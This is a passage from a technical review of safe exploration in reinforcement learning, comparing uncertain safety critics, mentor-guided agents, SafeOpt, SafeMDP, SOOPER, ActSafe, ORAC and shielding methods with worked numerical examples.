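Even with the signs reversed, w depends on the uncertainty of the recorded action, not that of the alternatives. Suppose the critic is a table and a batch contains 64 corridor trips from the same junction. The corridor's score is 1/64, which gives a weight of about 0.016. With only one such trip, the weight would be 0.69. Each record therefore pushes the ramp's estimate up about 45 times less when there are 64 trips than when there is one, because the corridor is less uncertain, even though the ramp is just as uncertain as before.

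### What interpolation assumes

Higher estimates in uncertain regions could still keep an agent away from them permanently. USC therefore includes a refinement step. It selects the recorded pairs with the highest uncertainty scores, finds nearby pairs with more certain predictions, and moves each uncertain estimate toward

ĉ = Σ w_k c_k,

where c_k is the cost of neighbour k and the weights w_k are proportional to 1/distance and add up to 1. Neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 with costs of 0, 0 and 1 would give a target of 0.14. A penalty discourages large changes from the critic's previous predictions.

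Interpolation assumes that danger varies smoothly and that the neighbours span the range of possible costs. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest input, so if every neighbour of a ramp trip is a crash-free corridor trip, the target is 0, even if the ramp is deadly. Distance affects only the relative weights, so if all the neighbours are equally far away, the target is the same whether that distance is 0.1 or 100. Murali and colleagues instead assume that safety changes no faster than a known rate, which gives an upper bound that rises with distance. If the corridor's cost is 0.01 and cost can rise by at most 0.2 per unit of distance, the bound is 0.11 half a unit away and 0.41 two units away.

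The step also refines only pairs already in the records, so it supplies no target for an untried action. That action's estimate can change only indirectly, as the network generalizes between similar inputs. The published formula also appears to average the costs of single steps, but Q_C is meant to predict all future cost. If a crash is certain ten steps from now, the discounted future cost is about 0.60 with the experiments' discount factor of γ = 0.95, but the neighbours' immediate costs may all be 0, which would pull the estimate toward 0.

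### Results of the Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell and colleagues compared USC with a plain safety critic, a conservative one and a learner with no safety mechanism. They ran each method five times on six simulated tasks. In four of the tasks, a car had to reach a goal or press a button while avoiding hazards. In the other two, a robot arm had to reach a target and a half-cheetah robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit. The average costs per episode during training were:

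| Task | Budget | No safety mechanism | Plain critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, fewer hazards | 1 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Goal, more hazards | 5 | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| Button, fewer hazards | 5 | 9.50 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.01 |
| Button, more hazards | 5 | 10.30 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| Robot arm | 5 | 8.19 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.1 | 21.82 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

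USC exceeded the budget on four of the six tasks, though on one by only 1%. Bethell and colleagues report a reduction in safety violations of about 40%, which refers to the button task with fewer hazards. USC's cost on that task was 6.01, 37% lower than the 9.50 of the learner with no safety mechanism, but both older critics had lower costs than USC. On all four car tasks, the differences between USC and the conservative critic were small compared with the reported spread.

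USC's advantage is clearer in task performance. On the two button tasks, its average rewards during training were 6.38 and 7.69, against 5.48 and 6.45 for the conservative critic. In ten test runs per task after training, USC always pressed the right button, while the conservative critic's success rates were 70% and 80%. However, USC's test costs averaged 15.9 and 13.6, about three times the budget, compared with 7.9 and 14.1 for the conservative critic.

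To examine the gradients, the researchers compared the critics' predictions with a map of true costs for the goal task with more hazards. The mean squared error of the gradient was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for the plain critic and 0.10 for USC. USC's error was 83% lower than the plain critic's, which is the paper's headline figure, and 95% lower than the conservative critic's. The conservative critic had the lowest error on a separate measure of how well each critic distinguished hazardous regions from safe ones, at 0.04 compared with 0.08 for USC and 0.09 for the plain critic.

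The conservative critic distorted gradients on one task, but these results do not show that the distortion slowed learning. On that task, training with the conservative critic produced more reward than training with the plain critic (8.65 against 7.54) at a slightly lower cost, despite more than three times the gradient error. The worst stall occurred with the plain critic on the button task with more hazards, where the agent incurred no cost in the ten test runs but never pressed the right button.

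The refinement step seems to help with safety. Without it, USC had higher average costs on all six tasks, including 8.02 instead of 6.32 on the button task with more hazards. On the half-cheetah task, refinement reduced the average cost from 0.62 to 0.20 but reduced the reward from 6.64 to 3.76. So interpolation can help among familiar states, even though it cannot identify a danger unlike anything nearby. USC took up to twice as long to train as the other methods.

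### Why safety and eventual optimality conflict

More accurate critics can reduce needless caution, but no critic can learn about an action from data that contain no information about it. Suppose the ramp is either harmless and better than the corridor, or so dangerous that the first trip on it destroys the robot. Until the robot takes the ramp, it observes the same things in both cases, so the probability p that it ever takes the ramp is also the same. The robot is therefore destroyed with probability p if the ramp is dangerous, and never takes the better route with probability 1 − p if the ramp is harmless. These probabilities add up to 1, so no algorithm can make both small.

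Prior knowledge resolves the conflict if it rules out one of the worlds or reveals which one is real without a trial. The regret guarantees for algorithms such as DOPE avoid the conflict because they apply to problems that reset after every episode and have a budget that allows a small amount of harm.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues, that agents guaranteed to become optimal end up destroyed or incapacitated, concerns agents that get no resets. Such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment ν that a computer could simulate,

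V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1.

Here h is the history so far, V* is the best value achievable from that point on, and V^π is the value of the agent's policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled to the same range. A weaker version requires only that the gap between V* and V^π, averaged over time, shrink to zero.

The theorem's only assumption about the real environment, called "No Heaven", is that no course of action has a value approaching 1. Under this assumption, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. The paper proves a similar result for the weaker version of optimality.

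The proof relies on a lemma that such an agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose the agent takes the ramp 99 times and then never again, although it keeps returning to the junction. Suppose also that a second environment is identical except that the hundredth trip leads to maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that trip, so it cannot tell the two environments apart. In the second environment, it repeatedly passes up a value of 1, while the value of its own policy stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption. The gap between these values does not shrink to zero, which contradicts the guarantee that the agent becomes optimal in every computable environment. The same argument works for any number of trips and any computable sequence of actions.

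If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1%, this limit is 4.9% after 300 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only by losing the ability to destroy itself.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that stops exploring, because such an agent is not guaranteed to be optimal. Cohen and colleagues give an example with an agent that maximises its expected reward according to its current beliefs. One action always earns 0.5. The other earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that this time will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, which is better than the 0.5 from always taking the first. After a failed attempt at step 100,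 the agent is about 99% sure that the second action will never earn anything. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops. It may miss the higher reward, but stopping is reasonable given its beliefs. Likewise, the robot is not necessarily wrong to avoid the ramp if a crash would be irreversible and it has no other way to learn about the ramp.

### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee assigns probabilities to possible environments and to possible mentor policies. At each step, it lets the mentor act with a probability that depends on the expected information gain. Otherwise, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward.

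The paper proves that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero and that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The first result holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty and so can gain only a finite amount of information. Both results require Mentee's list of possible mentor policies to include the true one, and rewards in the distant future to count for little. Mentee does not have to become optimal, so the theorem about destruction does not apply to it. It is still not guaranteed to be safe, because it could make a fatal mistake when acting on its own predictions, and its exploration is only as safe as the mentor.

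In a test on a grid of 100 cells, each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward on average than either the mentor or the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

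*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm that can ask a mentor for help must either keep asking or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if there were no risk of catastrophe, both the regret and the rate of questions can fall to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to Markov decision processes with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states. Its algorithm's total regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, if what the agent learns in one state also applies to similar states.

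## Gathering evidence without giving up safety

An agent with no mentor has to learn about untried actions from its own experience. It can do so at limited risk if it can reliably return from wherever an action leads, or if it can predict the action's cost from similar actions it has already tried.

### A way back

People learning to fly a model helicopter first lift it just off the ground, where they can switch it off without damage. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turn this precaution into a constraint on planning. Under their definition, a policy is safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can get back to its home state with at least a set probability p. There must be a return policy π_r such that

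E[P(the agent gets from S_T back to s₀ by following π_r)] ≥ p,

where s₀ is the home state and S_T is the state at the recall time T. The average covers both chance and the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in.

A way back is useful only if the agent knows what it is. Suppose a room has two doors, one leading out and the other opening onto a stairwell that a robot would fall down. A robot that enters without knowing which is which has only a 50% chance of getting out, even though a safe route exists. The agent also can't plan with an average of the possible environments. If a door is equally likely to always open from the inside or never open, then in the average environment it opens half the time. A robot that kept trying the door would eventually get out of that environment, but its real chance of getting out is 50%.

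Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known. Their algorithm therefore plans with the average environment and subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move, which gives a lower bound on the probability of return. For a move that either always works or never does, with probability q of working, the penalty is 2q(1 − q) per attempt. In one test, the unknown height of a single square blocked the return path in one case out of five. With q = 0.8, the penalty is 0.32 per attempt, and the move takes an average of 1.25 attempts in the average environment. The total penalty is therefore 0.32 × 1.25 = 0.4, and the bound is 0.6. The true probability of return is 0.8, so the algorithm puts the risk of not returning at 0.4, twice its true value.

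The tests used grids in which the agent could go down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and could see the heights of neighbouring squares. In one grid, the agent at first rejected a move because it knew of no way back. It made the move after observations from other squares revealed a return path, so the evidence that showed the untried move was safe came entirely from other actions.

Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover on two square kilometres of Martian terrain. An explorer with no safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214 on a measure of how much it reduced uncertainty about the terrain. The safe explorer scored 7,680 when it required a 98% chance of return, 12,660 at 90% and 35,975 at 70%. At 100%, it could not explore at all. The constraint improved exploration here because an agent that gets stuck stops learning, but tightening it from 70% to 98%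 removed most of the gain.

### Inference from similar actions

The agent needs to predict an action's cost before taking it, because a way back doesn't prevent immediate damage. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that makes such predictions for problems with a single state. One application was choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice could cause pain.

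A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The designer supplies a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. Each measurement narrows the predictions for similar inputs. If the prior standard deviation is 1 and the agent measures the value at one input exactly, the standard deviation at another input falls to √(1 − k²), where k is the correlation between the two values. It falls to 0.44 if the correlation is 0.9, but only to 0.87 if it is 0.5.

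SafeOpt also assumes that the function changes no faster than a known rate L. Sui and colleagues require a reward to stay above a threshold. For a cost that must stay below a limit, the equivalent rule certifies an untried action x′ if some certified action x satisfies

U(x) + L × distance(x, x′) ≤ limit,

where U(x) is the upper confidence bound on the cost of x.

For example, suppose the delivery robot can vary its speed, and its cost at 1 metre per second is 0.01. The limit is 0.05, and cost changes by at most 0.1 for each metre per second. The robot can then certify speeds up to 1.4 metres per second. If it drives at 1.4 and finds a cost of 0.02, it can certify speeds up to 1.7. A cost of 0.03 at 1.7 extends the range to 1.9, and a cost of 0.04 at 1.9 extends it to 2.0. The steps shrink as the cost approaches the limit. If the robot's cost measurements are accurate only to within 0.005,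 each step is 0.05 metres per second shorter.

In each round, SafeOpt considers only certified actions that might be the best or might expand the certified region. An action might expand the region if the most favourable plausible measurement there would certify a new action. Of these candidates, SafeOpt tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain, so it doesn't waste trials on safe but mediocre actions far from the region's boundary.

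### Where the region stops growing

Suppose the robot's wheels vibrate at speeds between 2.0 and 2.4 metres per second, which raises the crash rate above 5%, but at 2.7 the rate is back to 2%. The robot will never certify 2.7 with this rule, because a safety margin wide enough to include 2.7 would also certify the unsafe speeds below it, which a correct bound can't do.

The region can also stop growing when nothing dangerous lies in between. If the ramp is far enough from the corridor that the bound on the ramp's cost is 0.11, the bound will still be 0.11 after a million corridor trips, because the corridor's cost is already known and the distance between the two does not change.

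Sui and colleagues therefore limit their optimality guarantee to the reachable region, which is everything an agent could certify as safe, starting from the initial safe set, if it could measure each certified action to within ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe action and, within a finite number of trials, finds an action whose reward is within ε of the best in that region. Besides the known rate L, the proof assumes a known limit on how irregular the function can be, measured by its norm in the space of functions that the kernel defines.

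The confidence intervals in the proof are extremely wide. They extend √β standard deviations on either side of the prediction, with

β = 2B + 300·γ_t·log³(t/δ),

where B is the limit on irregularity and γ_t is the most information that t measurements could provide about the function. After 100 measurements, with δ = 0.05 and γ_t as low as 1, the interval is more than 360 standard deviations on each side. Sui and colleagues themselves warn that overly conservative bounds slow the algorithm considerably.

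### A certified region with a way back

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extend SafeOpt to agents that move between states. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the safe region only if it can certify the state as safe from its predictions, the agent can reach the state in one step from the current region, and a path of certified states leads back. The agent then takes the shortest certified path to the most uncertain state that might expand the region and takes a measurement there. SafeMDP may be able to certify more states with the new data, and the cycle repeats until no state that might expand the region has an uncertainty above ε.

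The theorem assumes that transitions are known and deterministic, so the agent knows where each action leads and is uncertain only about safety. It also assumes the known rate L and the limit on irregularity, bounded measurement noise, and a starting set of safe states that the agent can travel between. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state and eventually certifies as safe the whole region that an agent with measurements accurate to ε could reach.

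Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120-by-70-metre map of Mars, with a rover that could climb slopes up to 30 degrees. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. A version that did not check for a safe way back soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target, and one that ignored the slope limit attempted an unsafe move at the edge of a crater. A third version kept both safety checks but did not aim for states that could expand the region known to be safe, so it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

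Turchetta and colleagues did not use the proof's confidence intervals in the test. They set β to 2, which gives about 1.4 standard deviations on each side, and aimed for safety in each round instead of over the whole run. As a precaution, they lowered the slope limit to 25 degrees. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and useful exploration, so the test mainly shows that the approach can work on one map and does less to confirm the theorem.

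Slope is a convenient measure of safety because the rover can record how close it came to the limit without failing. A cost that is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise provides much less information. To estimate a 2% crash rate to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence, the delivery robot would need about 3,000 trips, including about 60 crashes, and it would have to repeat those trips at every new speed.

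### SOOPER: the baseline policy as the way back

SafeMDP needs a map of every state and the routes between them, which is impractical for systems such as a fast-moving car. SOOPER, an algorithm that Wendl and colleagues introduced in January 2026, uses a baseline policy as a fallback instead. The agent may depart from the baseline's usual behaviour as long as the baseline could take over and finish the episode within the remaining safety budget.

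SOOPER learns a model of the environment that predicts the next state, μ(s,a), and gives an uncertainty for the prediction, σ(s,a). Every environment whose transitions stay within β·σ(s,a) of the predictions counts as plausible. The baseline's worst-case cost from state s is

V̄(s) = max over plausible environments of E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

where c_t is the cost at step t and γ is the discount factor. In place of this intractable maximum, the algorithm uses the predicted environment with a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

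Q(s,a) = E[Σ γ^t (c_t + w·σ(s_t,a_t))].

Here the agent takes action a in state s and the baseline chooses every action after that. Wendl and colleagues prove that the pessimistic estimate is at least as high as the worst-case cost if the weight w is large enough. The penalty therefore accounts for uncertainty about both the new action and whether the baseline can recover from wherever that action leads.

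The weight that the proof requires is

w = C·(γ/(1 − γ))·(1 + √m)·β/σ₀,

where C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a bound on the kernel, m is the number of state dimensions and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the environment's noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, m = 4, β = 2 and σ₀ = 0.1, the weight is 5,940. An uncertainty of just 0.001 at every step would then add 594 to the estimate, although the true discounted cost can't exceed 100. A designer would have to choose a much smaller weight for the agent to explore at all. In a balancing task, Wendl and colleagues found that larger weights made compliance more consistent, while smaller ones allowed higher reward.

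Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred to the pessimistic future cost. It carries out the action only if

cost so far + γ^t·Q(s_t,a_t) < d,

where d is the safety budget. Otherwise, the baseline takes over and stays in control until the end of the episode.

Suppose each scrape against a wall costs 1, the budget is 5 and there is no discounting. If the robot has scraped a wall twice and the pessimistic future cost of its next move is 2.5, the total is 4.5 and the robot may proceed. If it has scraped a wall three times and the future cost is 2.2, the total is 5.2 and the baseline takes over. An agent that has been lucky so far can therefore take actions that the same test would have ruled out after a few scrapes.

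The check works because it evaluates the next action before the agent takes it. If the action passes, the baseline can still finish within the budget on average, even after the action's worst plausible result. The guarantee applies to expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the budget through bad luck.

### Learning to avoid the switch

The switching rule keeps the agent safe but does not by itself teach it to do better than the baseline. SOOPER trains the policy in simulation, using the learned model. Whenever the switching rule would hand control to the baseline, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the baseline would have collected from that point on. If that estimate is 0.4 and a route that avoids the switch collects 0.9, the agent learns to take that route. The simulated problem has no separate safety constraint, so standard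 reinforcement learning methods can solve it.

In simulation, the agent also earns a bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty, σ(s,a). The bonus encourages it to look for higher reward among the behaviours that the switching rule already allows. It also leads the agent to explore uncertain regions with low expected reward, where new data can reduce the penalties and so allow new behaviour. An agent that pursued only reward might never collect these data, and so might never reach the best policy. DOPE similarly combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost, but it needs a table of states.

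When Wendl and colleagues removed the feature that ends simulated episodes in a balancing task and a racing task, the agent continued to incur high costs because nothing in training discouraged it from triggering the switch. With the feature in place, the agent relied on the baseline less and less as training went on.

### What SOOPER's theorems assume

The first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER keeps its expected discounted cost within the budget in every episode. It assumes that:

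- the environment's noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step;
- the dynamics, reward and cost change no faster than known rates;
- the dynamics have a known limit on irregularity, as in SafeOpt;
- the true environment stays within the model's uncertainty bounds throughout learning;
- the baseline policy is safe in every environment that was plausible at the start.

The second theorem limits regret. Under the same assumptions, the total over N episodes grows at most in proportion to

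Γ^(7/2)·√N,

where Γ is the most information the agent could gain about the environment from about N log N steps. The average loss per episode shrinks toward zero only if Γ grows slowly enough. If Γ grew as N^0.2, for example, the bound would grow as N^1.2, faster than the number of episodes, and would say nothing useful.

If nothing links the ramp to the corridor, the model's uncertainty about the ramp stays high, and the switching rule rejects the ramp in every episode. The theorem's proof avoids this problem by assuming that the baseline is random, with Gaussian variation that gives every available action some chance of being chosen. While the baseline is in control, it occasionally tries actions that the switching rule would reject, and the agent learns from the results.

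A comparable baseline for the delivery robot might take the ramp in 1% of episodes. Even if the ramp always caused a crash, the expected cost would be 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199, well within the budget of 0.05. A baseline that never took the ramp would not meet the assumption, which in effect provides a safe way to try everything.

How much this helps depends on how random the baseline is. For a single action that ranges from −1 to 1, the proof contains the factor exp(2/σ_a²), where σ_a is the standard deviation of the baseline's actions. The factor is about 3,000 if σ_a is 0.5 and about 10^87 if σ_a is 0.1, and the regret bound contains the square of this factor. The theorem shows that the agent will eventually approach the best policy, but for a nearly predictable baseline the bound is too large to give a realistic estimate of how long that will take.

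Two further conditions are that the best policy's expected cost is strictly below the budget and that, from every state, the baseline's expected cost is no higher than the best policy's. If the second condition fails, the switching rule may always intervene before the agent can follow the best policy. SOOPER then approaches the best policy among those from which the baseline can still take over safely, so, as with SafeOpt, the starting point limits what the agent can reach.

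### Experiments with SOOPER

In practice, SOOPER estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks that predict the next state. Networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the experiments, which test whether the method stays safe without it.

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks. They trained the baseline under altered dynamics and then let the agent learn under the true ones, as when a robot trains in an imperfect simulator before it enters the real world. They compared SOOPER with two standard constrained learners and SAILR, another method that falls back on a safe policy. Over five random seeds, SOOPER stayed within its budget on every task throughout learning, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every competitor that also stayed within budget. SOOPER also stayed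 within its budget on a balancing task in which the agent received only small greyscale images, and its performance was close to the best possible.

Another test started without a simulator. The researchers trained a cautious baseline on two million recorded steps of a navigation task, and SOOPER then continued learning online. It earned more reward than the competitors and kept within the budget. Learning online can correct a mistaken label of "dangerous", which an offline agent would keep until someone retrained it.

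The hardest test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller acted 60 times a second, with delays in steering and position measurements. The baseline came from a simulator based on the car's physics. In five runs with different random seeds, SOOPER ended with about twice the baseline's reward and satisfied the safety constraint throughout training. Few safe-exploration methods have had a test like this, though five runs of one task can't show how often rare failures would occur.

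The quality of the baseline affected how fast the agent learned. In a navigation task with a smaller goal than the baseline had trained on, the researchers replaced the baseline with a simple rule that braked the robot. The robot stayed safe but learned more slowly. When they kept the baseline as a fallback but trained the new policy from scratch, the agent failed to learn the task within 200 episodes. A good baseline therefore both keeps the agent safe and gives it useful behaviour to start from.

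SOOPER met the safety constraint on all five simulated tasks even when one of the theorem's assumptions failed. The researchers added uniform random noise of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, although the baselines had been trained without noise. The result suggests that the baselines were cautious enough to tolerate the noise.

### Exploring before pursuing reward

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) divides learning into two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores the task's reward and picks the safe policy that passes through the most uncertain situations. It then stops expanding the safe region for its own sake and pursues reward within it.

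The theoretical version of ActSafe starts from a set of policies already known to be safe. A new policy π joins the set if some policy π′ in it satisfies

P(π′) + D(π,π′) ≤ d,

where P(π′) is the cost of π′ in the worst plausible environment and D is an upper limit on how much more π could cost. This is SafeOpt's rule with whole policies in place of single actions.

The limit D grows quickly with episode length. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the known rates of change for cost and dynamics are both 1. If the safe policy leaves a slack of 5, the new policy's actions can differ from the old one's by only about 0.00005 on average. The practical version of ActSafe drops this rule and accepts any policy whose estimated cost is within the budget under every model in an ensemble.

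Under assumptions similar to SOOPER's, As and colleagues prove that ActSafe is safe in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. After the first stage, its reward is within ε of the best achievable in the region it can reach after a given number of expansions. The required number of episodes includes a factor of the episode length to the sixth power, which grows 64-fold when the length doubles. The theorem does not bound reward during the first stage, which could be arbitrarily poor. SOOPER's agent pursues reward from the start, so its regret bound includes the reward lost in early episodes.

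In small tasks with a Gaussian process model, ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration. The same algorithm without pessimism did incur costs, as did an exploration method with no safety constraint. On the pendulum swing-up task, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

For tasks with camera images, the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data in a warm-up period when violations did not count. According to As and colleagues, safety is impractical for a neural network with random starting weights and no other knowledge. They compare the warm-up to supervised practice in a controlled setting. Afterwards, ActSafe violated its constraints much less than three established methods did, with slightly less reward than the best of them. These results show that the agent can use early data to become safer, but not that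 it can be safe from its first step.

The separate exploration stage was most useful when rewards were rare. In three navigation tasks that gave no reward until the agent reached its goal, ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued reward from the start, because the rare rewards gave that version little incentive to explore. SOOPER addresses this problem with an uncertainty bonus instead of a separate stage.

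### Optimism about cost

SOOPER and ActSafe use uncertainty to choose where to explore, but count it against an action when checking its safety. ORAC, the algorithm in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, counts uncertainty in an action's favour both when choosing where to explore and when checking safety. It was designed for risk-averse agents, such as the one that got stuck on the grid with the guard.

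ORAC trains several cost critics and explores with the lower bound

mean − k × standard deviation,

the reverse of the pessimistic formula. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the critics' estimates for an action average 0.07. If their standard deviation is 0.03 and k is 1, the lower bound is 0.04 and the action appears acceptable. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.01 without changing the average, the bound rises to 0.06 and the action appears too costly. The agent is therefore most willing to try a seemingly dangerous action when it knows least about it.

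The algorithm doesn't pick actions by this bound alone. It starts from the action its ordinary policy would take on average and shifts it in the direction that most improves optimistic reward minus weighted optimistic cost. The shift is largest early in training and shrinks steadily to zero. The weight on cost is

λ − (limit − optimistic cost),

with a minimum of 0. If λ is 2, the limit is 5 and the optimistic cost is 1, the formula gives −2, so the weight becomes 0 and the shift follows reward alone. A low cost estimate thus encourages exploration twice, by making the action look cheap and by making cost matter less.

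On the guarded grid, ORAC needed fewer steps than the established risk-averse method to find the safe long path. With a 10% chance of a guard, ORAC took 263,000 steps on average and the risk-averse method took 425,000, counting each failed run as 500,000.

The gains were smaller on two simulated navigation tasks, in which a robot had to reach a goal or press a button. The limit was 10, and the costs below are averages over the worst half or worst quarter of episodes after training:

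| Task | Episodes that count | ORAC: reward, cost | Established method: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Worst half | 34.2, 8.9 | 33.8, 8.7 |
| Goal | Worst quarter | 32.8, 10.0 | 32.1, 10.6 |
| Button | Worst half | 13.9, 9.6 | 14.2, 11.9 |
| Button | Worst quarter | 11.2, 12.7 | 10.1, 11.4 |

ORAC met the limit in three of the four settings and the established method met it in one, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In a simulation of a building's energy use during random power cuts, ORAC earned more reward than the established method at nearly the same cost, and both stayed within the limit.

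These costs come from evaluating the trained policies, so they do not include harm done by exploratory actions during training. If the ramp always made the delivery robot crash, a robot using an optimistic estimate would still drive up it to find out. That may be acceptable in a simulator, where a crash does no harm, and ORAC's goal is a policy that is safe after training. For safety during training, the paper proposes as future work an agent that switches between optimism and caution depending on whether it is meeting its constraint.

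## Shields and pessimism about unknown outcomes

Most of the methods so far estimate an action's danger from experience with that action or similar ones. A shield can allow or block an action before the agent has any experience, because it relies on what the designers already know about where each action can lead. When that knowledge is incomplete, the shield also needs an assumption about the unknown outcomes, and recent shields use the worst case.

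### The classic shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a safety rule and an abstraction that the designers supply. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the tank never overflows". The abstraction is a simplified model that lists the possible outcomes of each action and needs no probabilities. An algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment in which the worst listed outcome always occurs. It finds every situation from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent in those situations.

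Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. Within these limits, the agent can learn to save energy.

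A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose an action and replaces it if it is unsafe. This also works for an agent that has finished learning. With either shield, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions by itself, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the agent could no longer be sure of following the rule afterwards. The classic shield is therefore already pessimistic about outcomes, since it guards against every outcome the abstraction allows, however rare. It does not protect against outcomes that the designers left out of the abstraction.

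The number of times the agent has tried an action doesn't affect whether the shield blocks it. If the abstraction lists a crash as a possible result of the delivery robot taking the ramp, the shield blocks the ramp permanently. It would also block the corridor, where the robot crashes on 1% of trips, so the robot would have to stay parked.

### Shields that allow some risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, designed a shield for environments in which some risk is unavoidable. It requires the probability of each outcome. From these, a technique called model checking computes the risk of each action, meaning the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows an action a if

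δ × risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the shield is. With δ at 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the corridor is the safest route at 1%, the ramp passes with a risk of up to 2%. This rule always leaves the agent at least one action, but it sets no fixed limit on harm. If the safest action has a 30% risk, the shield allows risks of up to 60%.

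The calculation also assumes that the agent will act safely from then on. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices, each allowed, can lead to harm with high probability. A stricter version could assume the worst later choices, but might leave the agent with no permitted action.

The researchers tested the shield on the game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The shield needs to track only the positions of the player and the ghosts, which gives about 10^12 states for one maze compared with 10^50 for the full game. To predict the ghosts' moves, the researchers observed ghosts in small mazes and used the frequency of each move as its probability. A move they never observed gets a probability of 0, so this shield is optimistic about unseen behaviour.

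The shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84% over 300 training episodes in the smallest maze, which had one ghost. With two ghosts, the share rose from 4% to 40%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, which was too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

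### How shields differ from pessimistic critics

A cost critic needs no model of the environment, so it can work with camera images or other inputs for which nobody could list all the outcomes. But its estimate for an untried action depends on how the network generalizes, whereas a shield's decision depends on the designers' model.

| | Classic shield | Probabilistic shield | Pessimistic cost critic |
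|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Every possible outcome of each action | Every outcome and its probability | Records of past costs |
| Acts on | The choice of action | The choice of action | The policy's training and sometimes the choice of action |
| Untried actions | Same rule as for other actions | Same rule as for other actions | Higher estimates, if training works as intended |
| Guarantee | No violations if the list of outcomes is complete | Limited risk relative to the safest action, if the probabilities are right and later actions are safe | Expected cost within budget if the estimates are true upper bounds, which neural networks rarely ensure |

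The conservative safety critic rejects actions with high estimated costs and draws new ones. It acts much like a post-posed shield, but uses a learned estimate instead of a model.

### The worst probabilities the data allow

The two approaches overlap when the agent has to learn the probabilities from data. A robust shield gives each probability an interval instead of a single value and computes the risk of an action from the worst values in the intervals. The resulting model is an interval Markov decision process, one type of robust Markov decision process.

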